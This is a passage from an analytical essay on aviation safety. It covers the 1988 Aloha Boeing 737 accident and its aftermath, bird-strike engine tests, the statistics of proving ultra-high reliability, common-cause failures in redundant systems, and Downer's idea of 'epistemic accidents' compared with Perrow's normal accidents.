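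The NTSB refused to reopen the investigation. Its chairman, James Hall, agreed that a fluid hammer could be devastating but called Austin's account of Lansing's role in it conjecture. Brian Richardson, who had led the group that studied the break-up, told Stoller that Austin "may well have nailed the cause" and that he too had assumed the break began near the place Austin identified. But Richardson stood by the official conclusions, and he had written to Austin that investigators never thought the hole stayed small long enough to be plugged.

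A Boeing engineer replied that computer simulations of a blocked 40-inch hole in 1965 showed only that the cabin kept its pressure for longer. This doesn't fully answer Austin, who was describing a local surge lasting a fraction of a second. Boeing's tests after the accident provide a better answer, because cracked panels broke apart even though nothing had blocked a hole in them. Multiple site damage could therefore have removed the roof without a fluid hammer, but a fluid hammer can't be ruled out without the missing wreckage. The FAA told Austin in 1998 that it intended to study the idea, then said that Congress had cut its research budget.

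### What changed after 1988

The FAA began issuing new directives on the 737's joints within weeks of the accident, and reports of cracks then came in from across the world's fleet. The FAA concluded that other airlines had also inspected lap joints poorly.

It also began to rely less on inspection. It required airlines to replace the upper row of rivets on the older 737s with rivets whose heads sit on top of the skin and need no recess. Airlines also had to adopt corrosion control programmes. By 1990 manufacturers were tying structural work to an aircraft's age. The Flight Safety Foundation (1990) described a list of 31 modifications for Boeing 747s approaching 20,000 flights.

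Research also expanded. The FAA held a three-day meeting on ageing aircraft soon after the accident and set up a National Aging Aircraft Research Program, which *Aging Aircraft and Structural Airworthiness* presents as a response to the public's loss of confidence in how airlines maintained old aircraft. In 1989 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, testified that predicting fatigue was still a serious problem and that the existing ways of finding cracks were extremely tedious.

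The NTSB recommended requiring a fatigue test of the full structure, to at least twice its expected life, for new designs and for existing jets that had not had one. Boeing's half-fuselage had already passed a test of that length, so the recommended test would not necessarily have exposed the problem at Aloha. The NTSB acknowledged that testing was no substitute for inspecting aircraft throughout their lives. Since 1998, FAA certification rules have required manufacturers to have enough evidence from full-scale fatigue tests that widespread fatigue damage will not occur within the number of flights the aircraft is designed to make.

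The NTSB had also warned in 1989 that replacing the upper rivets would keep old 737s flying long enough for cracks to form lower in the joint, where the outer skin would hide them. In December 1998, a Delta Air Lines technician working nearby happened to notice two cracks in the lower skin of a Boeing 727, a related aircraft. They were the ends of a single 20-inch crack that ran under the outer skin and had formed when small cracks at the rivet holes joined. The aircraft had made 55,439 flights, and its design goal was 60,000. Boeing had added an inspection of this area to its programme in 1993, but the FAA did not make it compulsory until June 1998, and airlines then had more than a year to begin. For the 737, two directives in 2002 required airlines to cut out and replace parts of the lap joints.

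On 25 May 2002 a China Airlines Boeing 747 broke up over the Taiwan Strait, killing all 225 people on board. Its tail had struck a runway 22 years earlier, and the repair had covered scratches in the skin without removing them. Cracks grew from many points along the scratches until the fuselage failed.

The FAA's general rule on widespread fatigue damage took effect on 14 January 2011. It requires manufacturers to set a limit, in flights or flying hours, beyond which airlines may not operate an aircraft unless new evidence supports an extension. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Crackdown on Fatigue*, manufacturers had between 18 months and five years to comply, depending on the aircraft, and airlines had a further two and a half to six years. The last deadlines could fall as late as 2022, 34 years after the accident.

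## What tests and calculations can show about rare failures, 1974 to 2010

Boeing's fatigue test of half a 737 fuselage produced no major cracks, yet Aloha's 737 lost its roof after far fewer flights than the test had simulated. In hindsight, Boeing seems to have run the wrong test. Downer argues that engineers can never be certain they are running the right one, a claim he takes from philosophers and sociologists of science. Separately, computer scientists and statisticians argued in the early 1990s that even a perfect test for very rare failures would take far too long.

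### Why a test never quite settles the matter

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis on its own. To get a prediction from it, they must add other assumptions, such as that the instruments work and the sample is typical. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but scientists can't tell which by logic alone. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can keep any belief despite contrary evidence if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine which theory to accept.

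A successful test has the same weakness. An earlier overpressure test had protected the Comet's test section from fatigue, so the fatigue test did not expose a false belief about the aircraft.

Sociologists took up the problem in the 1970s. David Bloor argued in 1976 that true and false beliefs can look alike to the people who hold them, so sociologists should study both in the same way. Downer calls this view finitism, a word sociologists also use for the claim that the past uses of a term don't fix its next use. Downer (2019) explains in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* that the name refers to the finite number of factors testers can control, out of the countless factors that might affect a test's result. Finitists can accept that there is a truth about how a fuselage will crack, but they hold that people can compare a belief with that truth only through further beliefs.

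In 1974 Harry Collins described how scientists tried to copy a new type of laser, the TEA laser. They had to decide which features of the original a copy must share, such as the thickness or colour of the wires, but they could switch the copy on to see whether it worked. Physicists looking for gravitational waves in the early 1970s had no such check. To tell whether a detector worked, they needed to know whether there were waves for it to register, which was what they were using it to find out. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

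Most engineers, like the laser builders, can try the machine and see whether it works. But engineers who need to know that a part will fail less than once in a billion hours are closer to the gravitational-wave physicists, because they can't check the test against the right answer, which will emerge only after many years of service, if at all.

Trevor Pinch applied these ideas to technology in 1993, arguing that anyone who relies on a test must judge the test similar enough to real use. Engineers often know how uncertain this judgement is. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, cites Donald MacKenzie's finding that people who tested American ballistic missiles privately doubted how far their results applied to operational use. MacKenzie also found that outsiders tend to trust such results more than the engineers who produce them do.

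Some tests still deserve more trust than others. It is logically possible that the colour of the wires in a laser matters, though nobody has a good reason to worry about it. The philosophical argument shows that any test could mislead, but how often tests mislead in ways that matter is an empirical question.

### Firing birds into jet engines

In a safety test, engineers try to include everything in the real world that could affect the result, without endangering people, whereas an engineer measuring the strength of a metal tries to exclude everything except the metal and the load. Engineers designing a safety test therefore have to know what could affect the result. Downer examined this problem of relevance in a 2007 study of the tests in which engineers fire birds into jet engines.

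The danger is real. In 1960 an Eastern Airlines aircraft hit a flock of starlings after leaving Boston and crashed, killing 62 people. Before the FAA will certify a new engine, its maker must show that it can swallow birds safely. Downer (2009), in *Epistemological Chicken*, describes how engineers fix the engine to an outdoor stand, run it at high speed and shoot dead birds into it with a compressed-air cannon. The requirements at that time were roughly these:

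| Birds | The engine fails the test if |
|---|---|
| One of 4 pounds (8 pounds for very large engines) | It breaks up, catches fire, throws blade fragments through its casing or will not shut down |
| Eight of 1.5 pounds, in quick succession | Any of the above happens, it loses more than 25 per cent of its output, or it fails within five minutes |
| Sixteen of 3 ounces, in quick succession | The same as for the 1.5-pound birds |

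The FAA specified the weight of the birds but not the species. Testers often use chickens, which are cheap but seldom get sucked into jet engines in service. A gull or duck of the same weight has a different shape and density, which can change the "slice mass", the amount of the bird that each fan blade cuts off. After an American Airlines engine sucked in a cormorant in 2004, the airline's spokesperson said the damage was severe because the bird was "chunkier" and bonier than others.

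Critics also doubted that an orderly series of sixteen birds resembled a flock. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway at Dallas, and another left more than 200 dead gulls at Daytona Beach.

A more technical dispute concerned the test speed. The cannon fires birds at 200 knots, about the speed of an airliner taking off or landing, but airliners may fly at 250 knots below 10,000 feet. The FAA argued that 200 knots was the harder test because it gave the worst combination of slice mass and angle of impact. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer 2009) reports that the Airline Pilots Association questioned whether anyone had proved this. Which speed is harder on an engine depends on which part is most vulnerable. In most modern engines that is the front edge of the fan blade, but a faster or heavier bird can put the root of the blade at greatest risk.

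Downer concludes that both sides relied on assumptions that were "untested (and untestable)". This is too strong for the dispute about speed, because engineers could fire birds at two identical engines at different speeds and measure the damage. The test would be expensive and its result might not hold for another engine design, but it would be evidence. A better argument for Downer is that there are too many such questions to test them all. Critics also disputed whether birds should hit the engine's housing and whether a carefully prepared test engine could stand in for one that had been in service for years.

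Some of the disagreements were about policy rather than knowledge. The tests included no volleys of large birds, although geese fly in flocks. In January 2009 a US Airways aircraft hit a flock of geese after leaving New York, lost power in both engines and came down in the Hudson River. Everyone survived. Downer accepts that an engine able to withstand such a flock would be far less efficient than modern ones. The gap in the tests therefore reflected a decision about how much efficiency to give up for protection, and that decision did not depend on a false belief.

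A test can also become less relevant when the conditions it represents change. The FAA revised its bird-ingestion rules in 2000, but they were soon considered insufficient. According to AIN's *Bird-ingestion Test Requirements Amended* (2007), changes in bird patterns near airports then prompted the agency to tighten the tests for new engines with the largest inlets.

In each of these disputes, somebody had already thought of the factor in question, but factors that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, Downer gives the example of a bacterium that a German company modified in the 1990s to turn plant waste into alcohol. According to Elaine Ingham, who led a study of it in Oregon, the US Environmental Protection Agency's first safety tests had used sterile soil. When Ingham's team put the bacterium into soil with its usual micro-organisms, the wheat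 growing there died within two weeks. How close the bacterium came to release is disputed, and Ingham withdrew a claim that the agency had formally approved field trials. The example still shows that testers can remove a factor that matters when they make a test cleaner.

### The reply from engineering practice

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, argued in 1990 that engineers want useful results and rarely run into the puzzles that worry philosophers. The historian Edward Constant similarly wrote in 1999 that "most of our stuff works most of the time." Pocket computers, for example, work even though nobody has solved the problem of relevance.

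In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer accepts this for most engineering but not for systems that must almost never fail. Calling a system extremely reliable means being nearly certain that it won't fail, so an engineer who is only fairly sure that a disaster is extraordinarily unlikely has not established that the disaster is that unlikely.

Suppose a machine has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour. It works most of the time, as Constant says. If its makers have overlooked a weakness that adds one failure per million hours, no user will notice. But in a flight-control system that is allowed only one failure per billion hours, the same weakness alone would cause a thousand times the allowed number of failures.

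This is a reply to Constant about what engineers can know in advance, but not about what they can build. A system may be extremely reliable even though nobody could have proved it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, distinguish achieving a level of reliability from showing that a system has it. They mention the US Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Airliners have also come close to the failure rates their makers calculated, and Downer attributes this to the industry's long experience with similar designs.

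### How long a test would take

The FAA requires each system on which an airliner's safety depends to fail less than once in a billion flying hours, a requirement engineers call ultra-high reliability. It is less extreme than it sounds, because an airliner has many such systems and a fleet flies many hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that if a system just meets the requirement, there is about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. (This is correct if each aircraft flies about 3,300 hours a year, for a total of about 100 million hours.)

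Suppose failures occur at random at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is then e^(−λt). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one per billion hours, engineers must run the test for so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it:

e^(−t ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 0.05

t = 1,000,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3,000,000,000 hours

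The test's 3 billion hours would take one copy of the system about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years. If one of them failed during the test, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* made a similar calculation for NASA with a stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Butler and Finelli thought developers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such expensive systems. With ten copies, the first failure would take an average of 114,155 years to occur.

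Littlewood and Strigini asked what an engineer with no prior opinion should believe after a test without failures. If the system has run for t₀ hours, they calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours as

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a one in two chance of running another 1,000 without failing and about a one in a million chance of running another billion. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the engineer must already have observed a billion. Someone who begins with a strong belief in the system can reach a more hopeful answer, but nearly all the confidence then comes from that belief rather than from the test.

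A good record with the same development method is one possible reason for such a belief. But if a method has succeeded in all of n previous projects, an engineer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 11 in 12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next system fails to meet the requirement.

Finding and fixing faults also helps less over time, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent as testers removed its first few bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet NASA's target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the twenty-third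 would take 340,000 years.

A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification. Littlewood and Strigini object that the proof covers only a formal description of the program and its surroundings. If that description leaves out something important about the real world, the proof's relevance to the program in use is again in doubt.

These limits don't apply to every system. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program received one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, they could test it to the same standard in about 16 months. Such testing might work for some equipment that acts only rarely, but not for a flight-control system that handles ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful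 case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini had already accepted that tests can establish more modest levels of reliability.

These calculations also all assume that the test reproduces the conditions of service, so three billion hours of testing under the wrong conditions would prove very little about an aircraft.

### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers try to get around the limits of testing with redundancy, adding a spare part that can take over if the first fails. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces the idea in complex systems to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 described how to build a reliable computer from unreliable components. Redundancy makes a system safer and lets engineers claim a level of reliability they could never demonstrate by testing the whole system.

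Suppose tests show that a part has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight. If two such parts fail independently, the chance that both will fail is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

Engineers tested for a component failure that happens once in 10,000 flights, then claimed that two such components would both fail on the same flight only once in 100 million flights. This claim depends on the assumption that the components fail independently.

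Now suppose that 1 per cent of each part's failures come from a cause that disables both parts, such as a shared design fault. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and its chance is 1 per cent of one in 10,000, or one in a million. The chance that both parts fail for separate reasons is about one in 100 million, which adds little to the total. The pair is therefore about 100 times as likely to fail as we would calculate by simple multiplication.

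Adding more parts does not solve this:

| Number of parts | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 1% of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in a million |
| Three | 1 in a trillion | About 1 in a million |

(The last line assumes that the shared cause disables all three parts.)

Many kinds of shared cause can make redundant parts fail together. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended out of the ash. The industry had thought the failure of all four engines so unlikely that it trained pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket shut down when it produced a number too large for it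 to handle, and its identical backup failed the same way within milliseconds. On a Lockheed L-1011, all three engines failed because the same maintenance staff had left out the seals on each of them.

A failing part can also damage the parts that are supposed to replace it. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems. Downer uses an imaginary aircraft to show that extra engines can therefore increase the risk of a crash. The aircraft can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing on a flight, independently of the others, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8 per cent. With four it is about 3.9 per cent, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the reduced risk of losing every engine. Boeing made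 the same kind of argument, with very different probabilities, for putting two engines on its 777.

Butler and Finelli explain why it is hard for engineers to measure how often parts fail together and include that in the calculation. Suppose that each of two versions of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and that both fail together once in 10 million hours. This is again a shared cause in 1 per cent of failures. Engineers could run the system for 100 years and would most likely never see the versions fail together. They might conclude that the versions were independent and multiply their hourly failure rates, which gives about one joint failure per 10 billion hours. The true rate would be 1,000 times higher. Measuring it directly would require the very long test that redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary.

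Another approach is design diversity, in which separate teams build different versions of the same thing in the hope that they will make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions of one program, running each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

One reason is that programmers make similar errors. Littlewood and Strigini give another, which applies even if the teams have nothing in common: some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each program fails on 1 per cent of the hard inputs and never on the easy ones. Each program then fails on one input in 10,000. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure on one input in 100 million, but both programs actually fail on

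1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

of inputs. Downer's example from aviation is a 20-pound swan, which will strain any engine built for 4-pound birds, whoever designed it.

Design diversity is still worth having. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that it can be expected to make software somewhat more reliable than a single version. But it is a mistake to treat different versions as fully independent in a safety calculation.

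### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Even a calculation that allows for shared causes may contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) proposed a way to account for this. They were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to humanity, and wanted to know whether experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could cause a global catastrophe.

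Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. An expert who calculates the risk gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The public needs to know P(X), the probability of catastrophe with no such condition. The two are related by

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. Then

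P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a lower figure in the report would make hardly any difference:

| Risk according to the report | Risk after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a million |
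| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | About 1 in a million |

Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is close to zero, a flaw could mean that the true risk is much higher, but at most slightly lower.

The other numbers are harder to obtain. To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract medical papers. They cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a study of *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, but most were slips in rounding or copying, which often leave a paper's conclusion intact. These figures show that experts make mistakes fairly often, but not how often safety arguments fail.

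The chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, and the total risk depends heavily on it. If that chance were one in a million in the example above, instead of one in 1,000, the total risk would be only two in a billion. The formula therefore doesn't prove that a system is dangerous, but it does show that a very small calculated risk is believable only if there is also good reason to think a mistake in the calculation would be rare or harmless.

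The debate about the collider illustrates both points. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. When the calculated probability is that small, the highest reasonable estimate of the risk depends almost entirely on the chance that the safety assessment is wrong. The actual risk could be lower, because the collider could be perfectly safe even if the assessment contained an error.

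Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or somebody may make a mistake in the calculation. Boeing's error about the 737 was mainly in the model, which did not allow for multiple site damage in a joint whose bond had failed, so checking the arithmetic again would not have revealed it.

They suggest looking for a second, independent argument. If each of two arguments has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments can share a cause of failure, just as engines can. If 1 per cent of the flaws affect both arguments, the chance that both are flawed rises to about one in 90,000. Downer describes a shared flaw at Fukushima, the Japanese nuclear plant that a tsunami flooded in 2011. The regulators' models of the flood defences used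 the same mistaken assumptions about earthquakes as the design.

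## The argument of 2010 and 2011: a second kind of unavoidable accident

An accident theorist could accept that tests sometimes mislead and still blame every misleading test on somebody, since a better test would have exposed the mistake. Downer, then a research officer at the London School of Economics, argued against this in his working paper of March 2010. He repeated the case that July in a short essay for Risk & Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010), and again in *737-Cabriolet* (2011), an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*. (A cabriolet is a convertible car.)

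### The argument and the definition

The July essay has the shortest version of the argument. With its steps separated, it runs as follows:

1. Some accidents happen because engineers believed something false about a machine.
2. No test, calculation or procedure can make engineers certain that such a belief is true, so even a belief with excellent support may be false.
3. Therefore some accidents happen without any earlier error that a perfect procedure would have caught.

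Downer calls these epistemic accidents. He defines them as accidents caused by a false technical assumption, where the engineers had "reasonable and logical reasons to hold that assumption before (if not after) the event". This excludes accidents caused by false beliefs that engineers held through carelessness.

Few people would dispute the first premise, but it leaves out many accidents. The essay in Risk & Regulation gives two examples that need no engineering explanation. In March 1994, an Aeroflot Airbus dived into the ground in Siberia after a pilot let his 15-year-old son sit at the controls. In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, in Germany, after the air traffic controller and the automatic collision-avoidance system gave conflicting instructions. The Russian crew had learned to obey the controller and the DHL crew to obey the system, so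 both aircraft descended. Engineers did not discover in either case that they had misunderstood how an aircraft behaves.

The second premise comes from finitism, the view that no finite body of evidence fully settles a claim. *737-Cabriolet* presents it as an attack on "realist epistemology", Downer's term for the assumption that engineers can know technical facts objectively and can therefore foresee failures. He offers a "constructivist" understanding of knowledge instead. But his argument requires much less, since a reader can reject constructivism and still accept that a careful engineer may be wrong about how a fuselage will crack.

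The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the two premises. Both would be true if engineers could never be certain but every false belief that had caused an accident was a careless one. Downer also needs some of the well-supported beliefs on which safety depends to be false. Suppose that the safety of an airliner depends on 1,000 such beliefs, each with a one in 10,000 chance of being false. Fifty different designs would then depend on 50,000 beliefs, of which about five would be false on average. These numbers are invented, but some well-supported beliefs will be false unless engineers are almost never wrong. Perrow similarly argues that a system with billions of possible coincidences will sooner or later produce one, even if the odds against each are a billion to one.

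Many false beliefs do no harm, so this reasoning makes epistemic accidents very likely in the long run without indicating how common they are.

The definition also differs from the conclusion, because it requires only reasonable grounds, while the conclusion mentions a perfect procedure. The Comet accidents fit the definition but not the conclusion. De Havilland had reasonable grounds for trusting its fatigue test, and Downer treats the Comet as a forerunner of Aloha. Yet a fatigue test on a cabin that had not been overpressurised would probably have exposed the problem, as the tank test at Farnborough later did. That test could have prevented the accidents, although nobody at the time had a strong reason to run it. "Unavoidable" is a fair description of epistemic accidents as a class, because no procedure is guaranteed to catch every false belief, but it is often too strong for a particular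 accident.

### Whether there was a warning to miss

Turner had also recognised that organisations simplify the world in order to act in it, and he thought that these simplifications masked the warnings of disaster. Downer replies that there may be no warnings to mask, because every working machine departs from its specification in many small ways, and before an accident the departure that matters can look like all the others. If so, researchers who search the record for a sign that people ignored or explained away will always find one, because they know the outcome.

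In his 2019 chapter, Downer applied this to the space shuttle Challenger. Vaughan had argued that engineers gradually came to accept damage to the booster seals as normal. Downer thinks her evidence also supports another reading, that the engineers had no way to tell in advance that this departure from prediction was more serious than the rest. He offered Challenger only as a possible case.

### How Downer reads Aloha

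Perrow would class Aloha as a component failure accident, which somebody should have been able to foresee and prevent, but Downer says nobody could have.

The NTSB had blamed the airline's maintenance, but Downer argues that an accident has causes at several levels. Aloha's maintenance explains why nobody found the cracks, but not why they took off 18 feet of roof. Boeing had believed that the tear straps would keep the aircraft safe even when inspectors missed something, and Downer considers the failure of this safeguard arguably the most significant cause.

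Downer deals with the NTSB's verdict in a footnote. He writes that American accident reports conventionally apportion blame. Aloha, he adds, protested that its aircraft met every relevant FAA requirement and that its maintenance was not unusual. He finds it telling that the airline suffered few sanctions, if any. That is weak evidence, because the regulator had approved the airline's arrangements and so had its own reasons not to punish it. The NTSB's finding that inspectors had missed cracks in another joint still stands. But poor maintenance explains only how the cracks grew so long, so Downer can fairly ask why the structure failed when Boeing had designed it to survive a 40-inch crack.

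Downer argues that Boeing's engineers could not have discovered their mistake by testing more carefully, because they relied on their theory to decide what to test. They tested for pressure cycles and broken engine blades because they expected those to be the dangers. They left out age, salt air and poor bonds, which all mattered at Aloha, so the results seemed to confirm the theory.

According to Downer, an ideal test would have covered every combination of climate and manufacturing defect, lasted for decades, and used hundreds or even thousands of aircraft. If Boeing had tested five climates and ten kinds of defect, with 20 aircraft for each combination, it would have needed 1,000 aircraft, more than three times as many as it ever built with the bonded joint. The test would also have had to run for about 19 years to reproduce the age of Aloha's 737.

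This shows that Boeing could not have tested for everything, but not that it could not have tested a lap joint with a failed bond. The company had known since the early 1970s that bonds were failing. Downer expected readers to disagree about the case. He calls Aloha "illustrative more than evidential" and says, correctly, that his thesis would survive without it, since refuting one example does not refute the premises. But if a critic can explain away each example in turn, the premises still imply that some epistemic accidents must happen, and there is no way of knowing whether there are many.

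### Five contrasts with normal accidents

Downer explains the new category mainly by comparing it with Perrow's:

| | Normal accidents | Epistemic accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Why nobody can predict them | Parts can interact in too many ways | A well-supported belief is false |
| Where they are more likely | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Whether they recur | Unlikely in the same form | Likely until engineers find the cause |
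| Effect on design theory | Rarely challenge it | Challenge it |
| What engineers can learn | Very little | A great deal |

**Unpredictability.** Normal accidents are hard to predict because small failures can combine in so many ways, even when engineers understand every part of the system and expect each kind of failure from time to time. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible sets of three, and a nuclear plant has far more parts. An epistemic accident may involve only one part, but the engineers are wrong about it, so checking more combinations would not help them.

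A panel made of a new composite material is neither complex nor tightly coupled, so Perrow's scheme gives no reason to consider it dangerous. Downer thinks its newness is itself a risk, because engineers lack the decades of research and service experience they have with aluminium. Perrow, by contrast, listed the "use of exotic new materials" among the things that make modern aircraft safer. Both may be right, because a stronger material can make familiar failures rarer while introducing new ones.

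Downer concedes that innovativeness is hard to measure, but says the same of complexity, coupling and even risk. Aircraft engineers knew few materials better than aluminium, which seems to make Aloha an awkward example, but he answers that experience can reveal surprises even in a well-established material. The aircraft's cold-bonded joint and long service were less familiar. Boeing had used the joint on only the first 291 737s, and only one other 737 had ever made as many flights. An old design can become experimental again when people use it for longer than anyone has before.

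Downer infers from the link with innovation that safe designs will be hard to replace. Much of what an industry learns from the failures of one design does not carry over to a very different one, even if the new design is better in theory.

Epistemic accidents are more likely to recur than normal accidents. If a billion equally likely combinations of small failures could wreck a plant, the chance that the next accident will repeat the last combination is one in a billion. Downer writes that if 10,000 identical reactors ran for 1,000 years, probably none would fail the way Three Mile Island did. But engineers build a false belief into every copy of a machine, so the same failure can happen again in another copy. Downer argues that if Aloha's 737 had vanished into the ocean, another of the same design and a similar age would soon have failed in a similar way. This had already happened with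 the Comet in 1954, when a second aircraft broke up before anyone knew what had destroyed the first.

In practice, some combinations of failures are more likely than others. At Three Mile Island, both the valve failure and the operators' mistake had happened before at other plants. Parts that fail often and operators with the same training will produce similar accidents more than once. The two kinds of accident therefore differ in degree.

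**Design theory.** The Aloha accident led engineers to revise their beliefs about how cracks join and what tear straps can do. Downer calls such beliefs "design paradigms", a term he borrows from Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote about the role of failure in design. By contrast, engineers learn nothing new about valves when another one sticks, because they already know that valves stick and fit them with warning lights and backups for that reason.

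The contrast is again less clear in practice. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the pumps because they had been trained to do so when the pressurizer was filling up. Engineers learned nothing new about valves from the accident, but they learned that this rule could mislead operators, which makes the accident partly epistemic.

Engineers can learn more from an epistemic accident than from a normal one. Preventing a particular coincidence achieves little if it will probably never happen again. Downer notes that engineers could have stopped the sequence at Three Mile Island by designing a nearly perfect safety valve for ten million dollars, but they could not have done the same for every component. All they can learn from a normal accident is that complex, tightly coupled systems sometimes have them. After an epistemic accident, they can discover a mistake and protect every machine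 that shares it.

Downer says that engineers learned so much from Aloha that there has never been another incident like it. No 737 has since lost its roof in the same way, but he overstates how complete the learning was. Small fatigue cracks later joined up unnoticed in a Boeing 727, and others destroyed a China Airlines 747.

Once engineers learn that a belief is false, they no longer have good reasons for holding it, so a later accident caused by the same belief would not be epistemic. Downer's example is the modified bacterium that regulators tested in sterile soil. He writes that if a future organism ruined the world's soils because regulators had again left the soil's own micro-organisms out of their tests, the catastrophe would not be an epistemic accident.

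### What changes in Perrow's theory

Downer presents his idea as a complement to Perrow's. He accepts that normal accidents exist, that nobody can prevent them all, and that they are a minority of accidents. He also defends Perrow against the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who had complained that the theory covers few accidents and offers little help in preventing them. Downer replies that a theory of unavoidable accidents is valuable because it identifies some accidents that better organisation will not prevent.

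He rejects Perrow's treatment of all other accidents as avoidable. If component failure accidents can also be unavoidable, complexity and coupling are not the only sources of inevitable disaster. Designers who follow Perrow's advice to make a system simpler and add slack will have fewer normal accidents, but a simple, loosely coupled system can still fail because its design depends on a false belief.

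Perrow recognized that engineers do not fully understand some processes they rely on, such as the chemical reactions in a rocket or the nuclear reactions in a power plant. Downer calls these known unknowns, because engineers know they do not fully understand them. He argues that Perrow overlooked the unknown unknowns, the mistakes engineers make about systems they think they understand.

Downer's own account of metal fatigue blurs this distinction. He reports that engineers regard even their most elaborate calculations of fatigue in real aircraft as informed guesses, and he quotes the trade publication *Air Safety Week*, which in 2005 called the subject "a dark black art". If the experts knew they were guessing, then fatigue was a known unknown, and trusting the guess starts to look like a gamble. Downer could best answer that the engineers were mostly unsure when cracks would start and how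 they would spread. Boeing added tear straps so that a wrong guess would not destroy the aircraft, and it was confident that the straps would work, so the flaw in this protection was the unknown unknown at Aloha.

### The DC-10 cargo door

Perrow had counted the failures of a cargo door on the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 as normal accidents. This was a problem for Downer because he holds that normal accidents hardly ever repeat, and the door had failed more than once.

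On 12 June 1972, American Airlines Flight 96 lost its rear cargo door over Windsor, Ontario, about five minutes after take-off from Detroit, as Air & Space Magazine's *A Tale of Two DC-10s* recounts. The crew managed to land, and everyone survived. In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door near Paris, at about 11,000 feet. According to the FAA, the sudden loss of pressure broke up the cabin floor, threw six passengers out of the aircraft, disabled one engine and damaged the controls to the tail. The aircraft crashed 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board.

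Downer argues that Perrow misclassified these accidents. The door latch was a single point of failure, meaning its failure alone could bring down the aircraft, so Perrow should have called them component failure accidents. Downer also lists them as epistemic accidents.

The first of these changes is convincing. Two weeks after the Windsor accident, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*, Dan Applegate wrote a memo to his manager at Convair, which built the DC-10's fuselage for McDonnell Douglas. Applegate, Convair's director of product engineering, warned that a sudden loss of pressure could be catastrophic because the passenger floor had no vents, and he recalled that the door had already blown off a test airframe in July 1970. If an engineer could trace the path from the door to the floor in advance, the interaction could have been anticipated.

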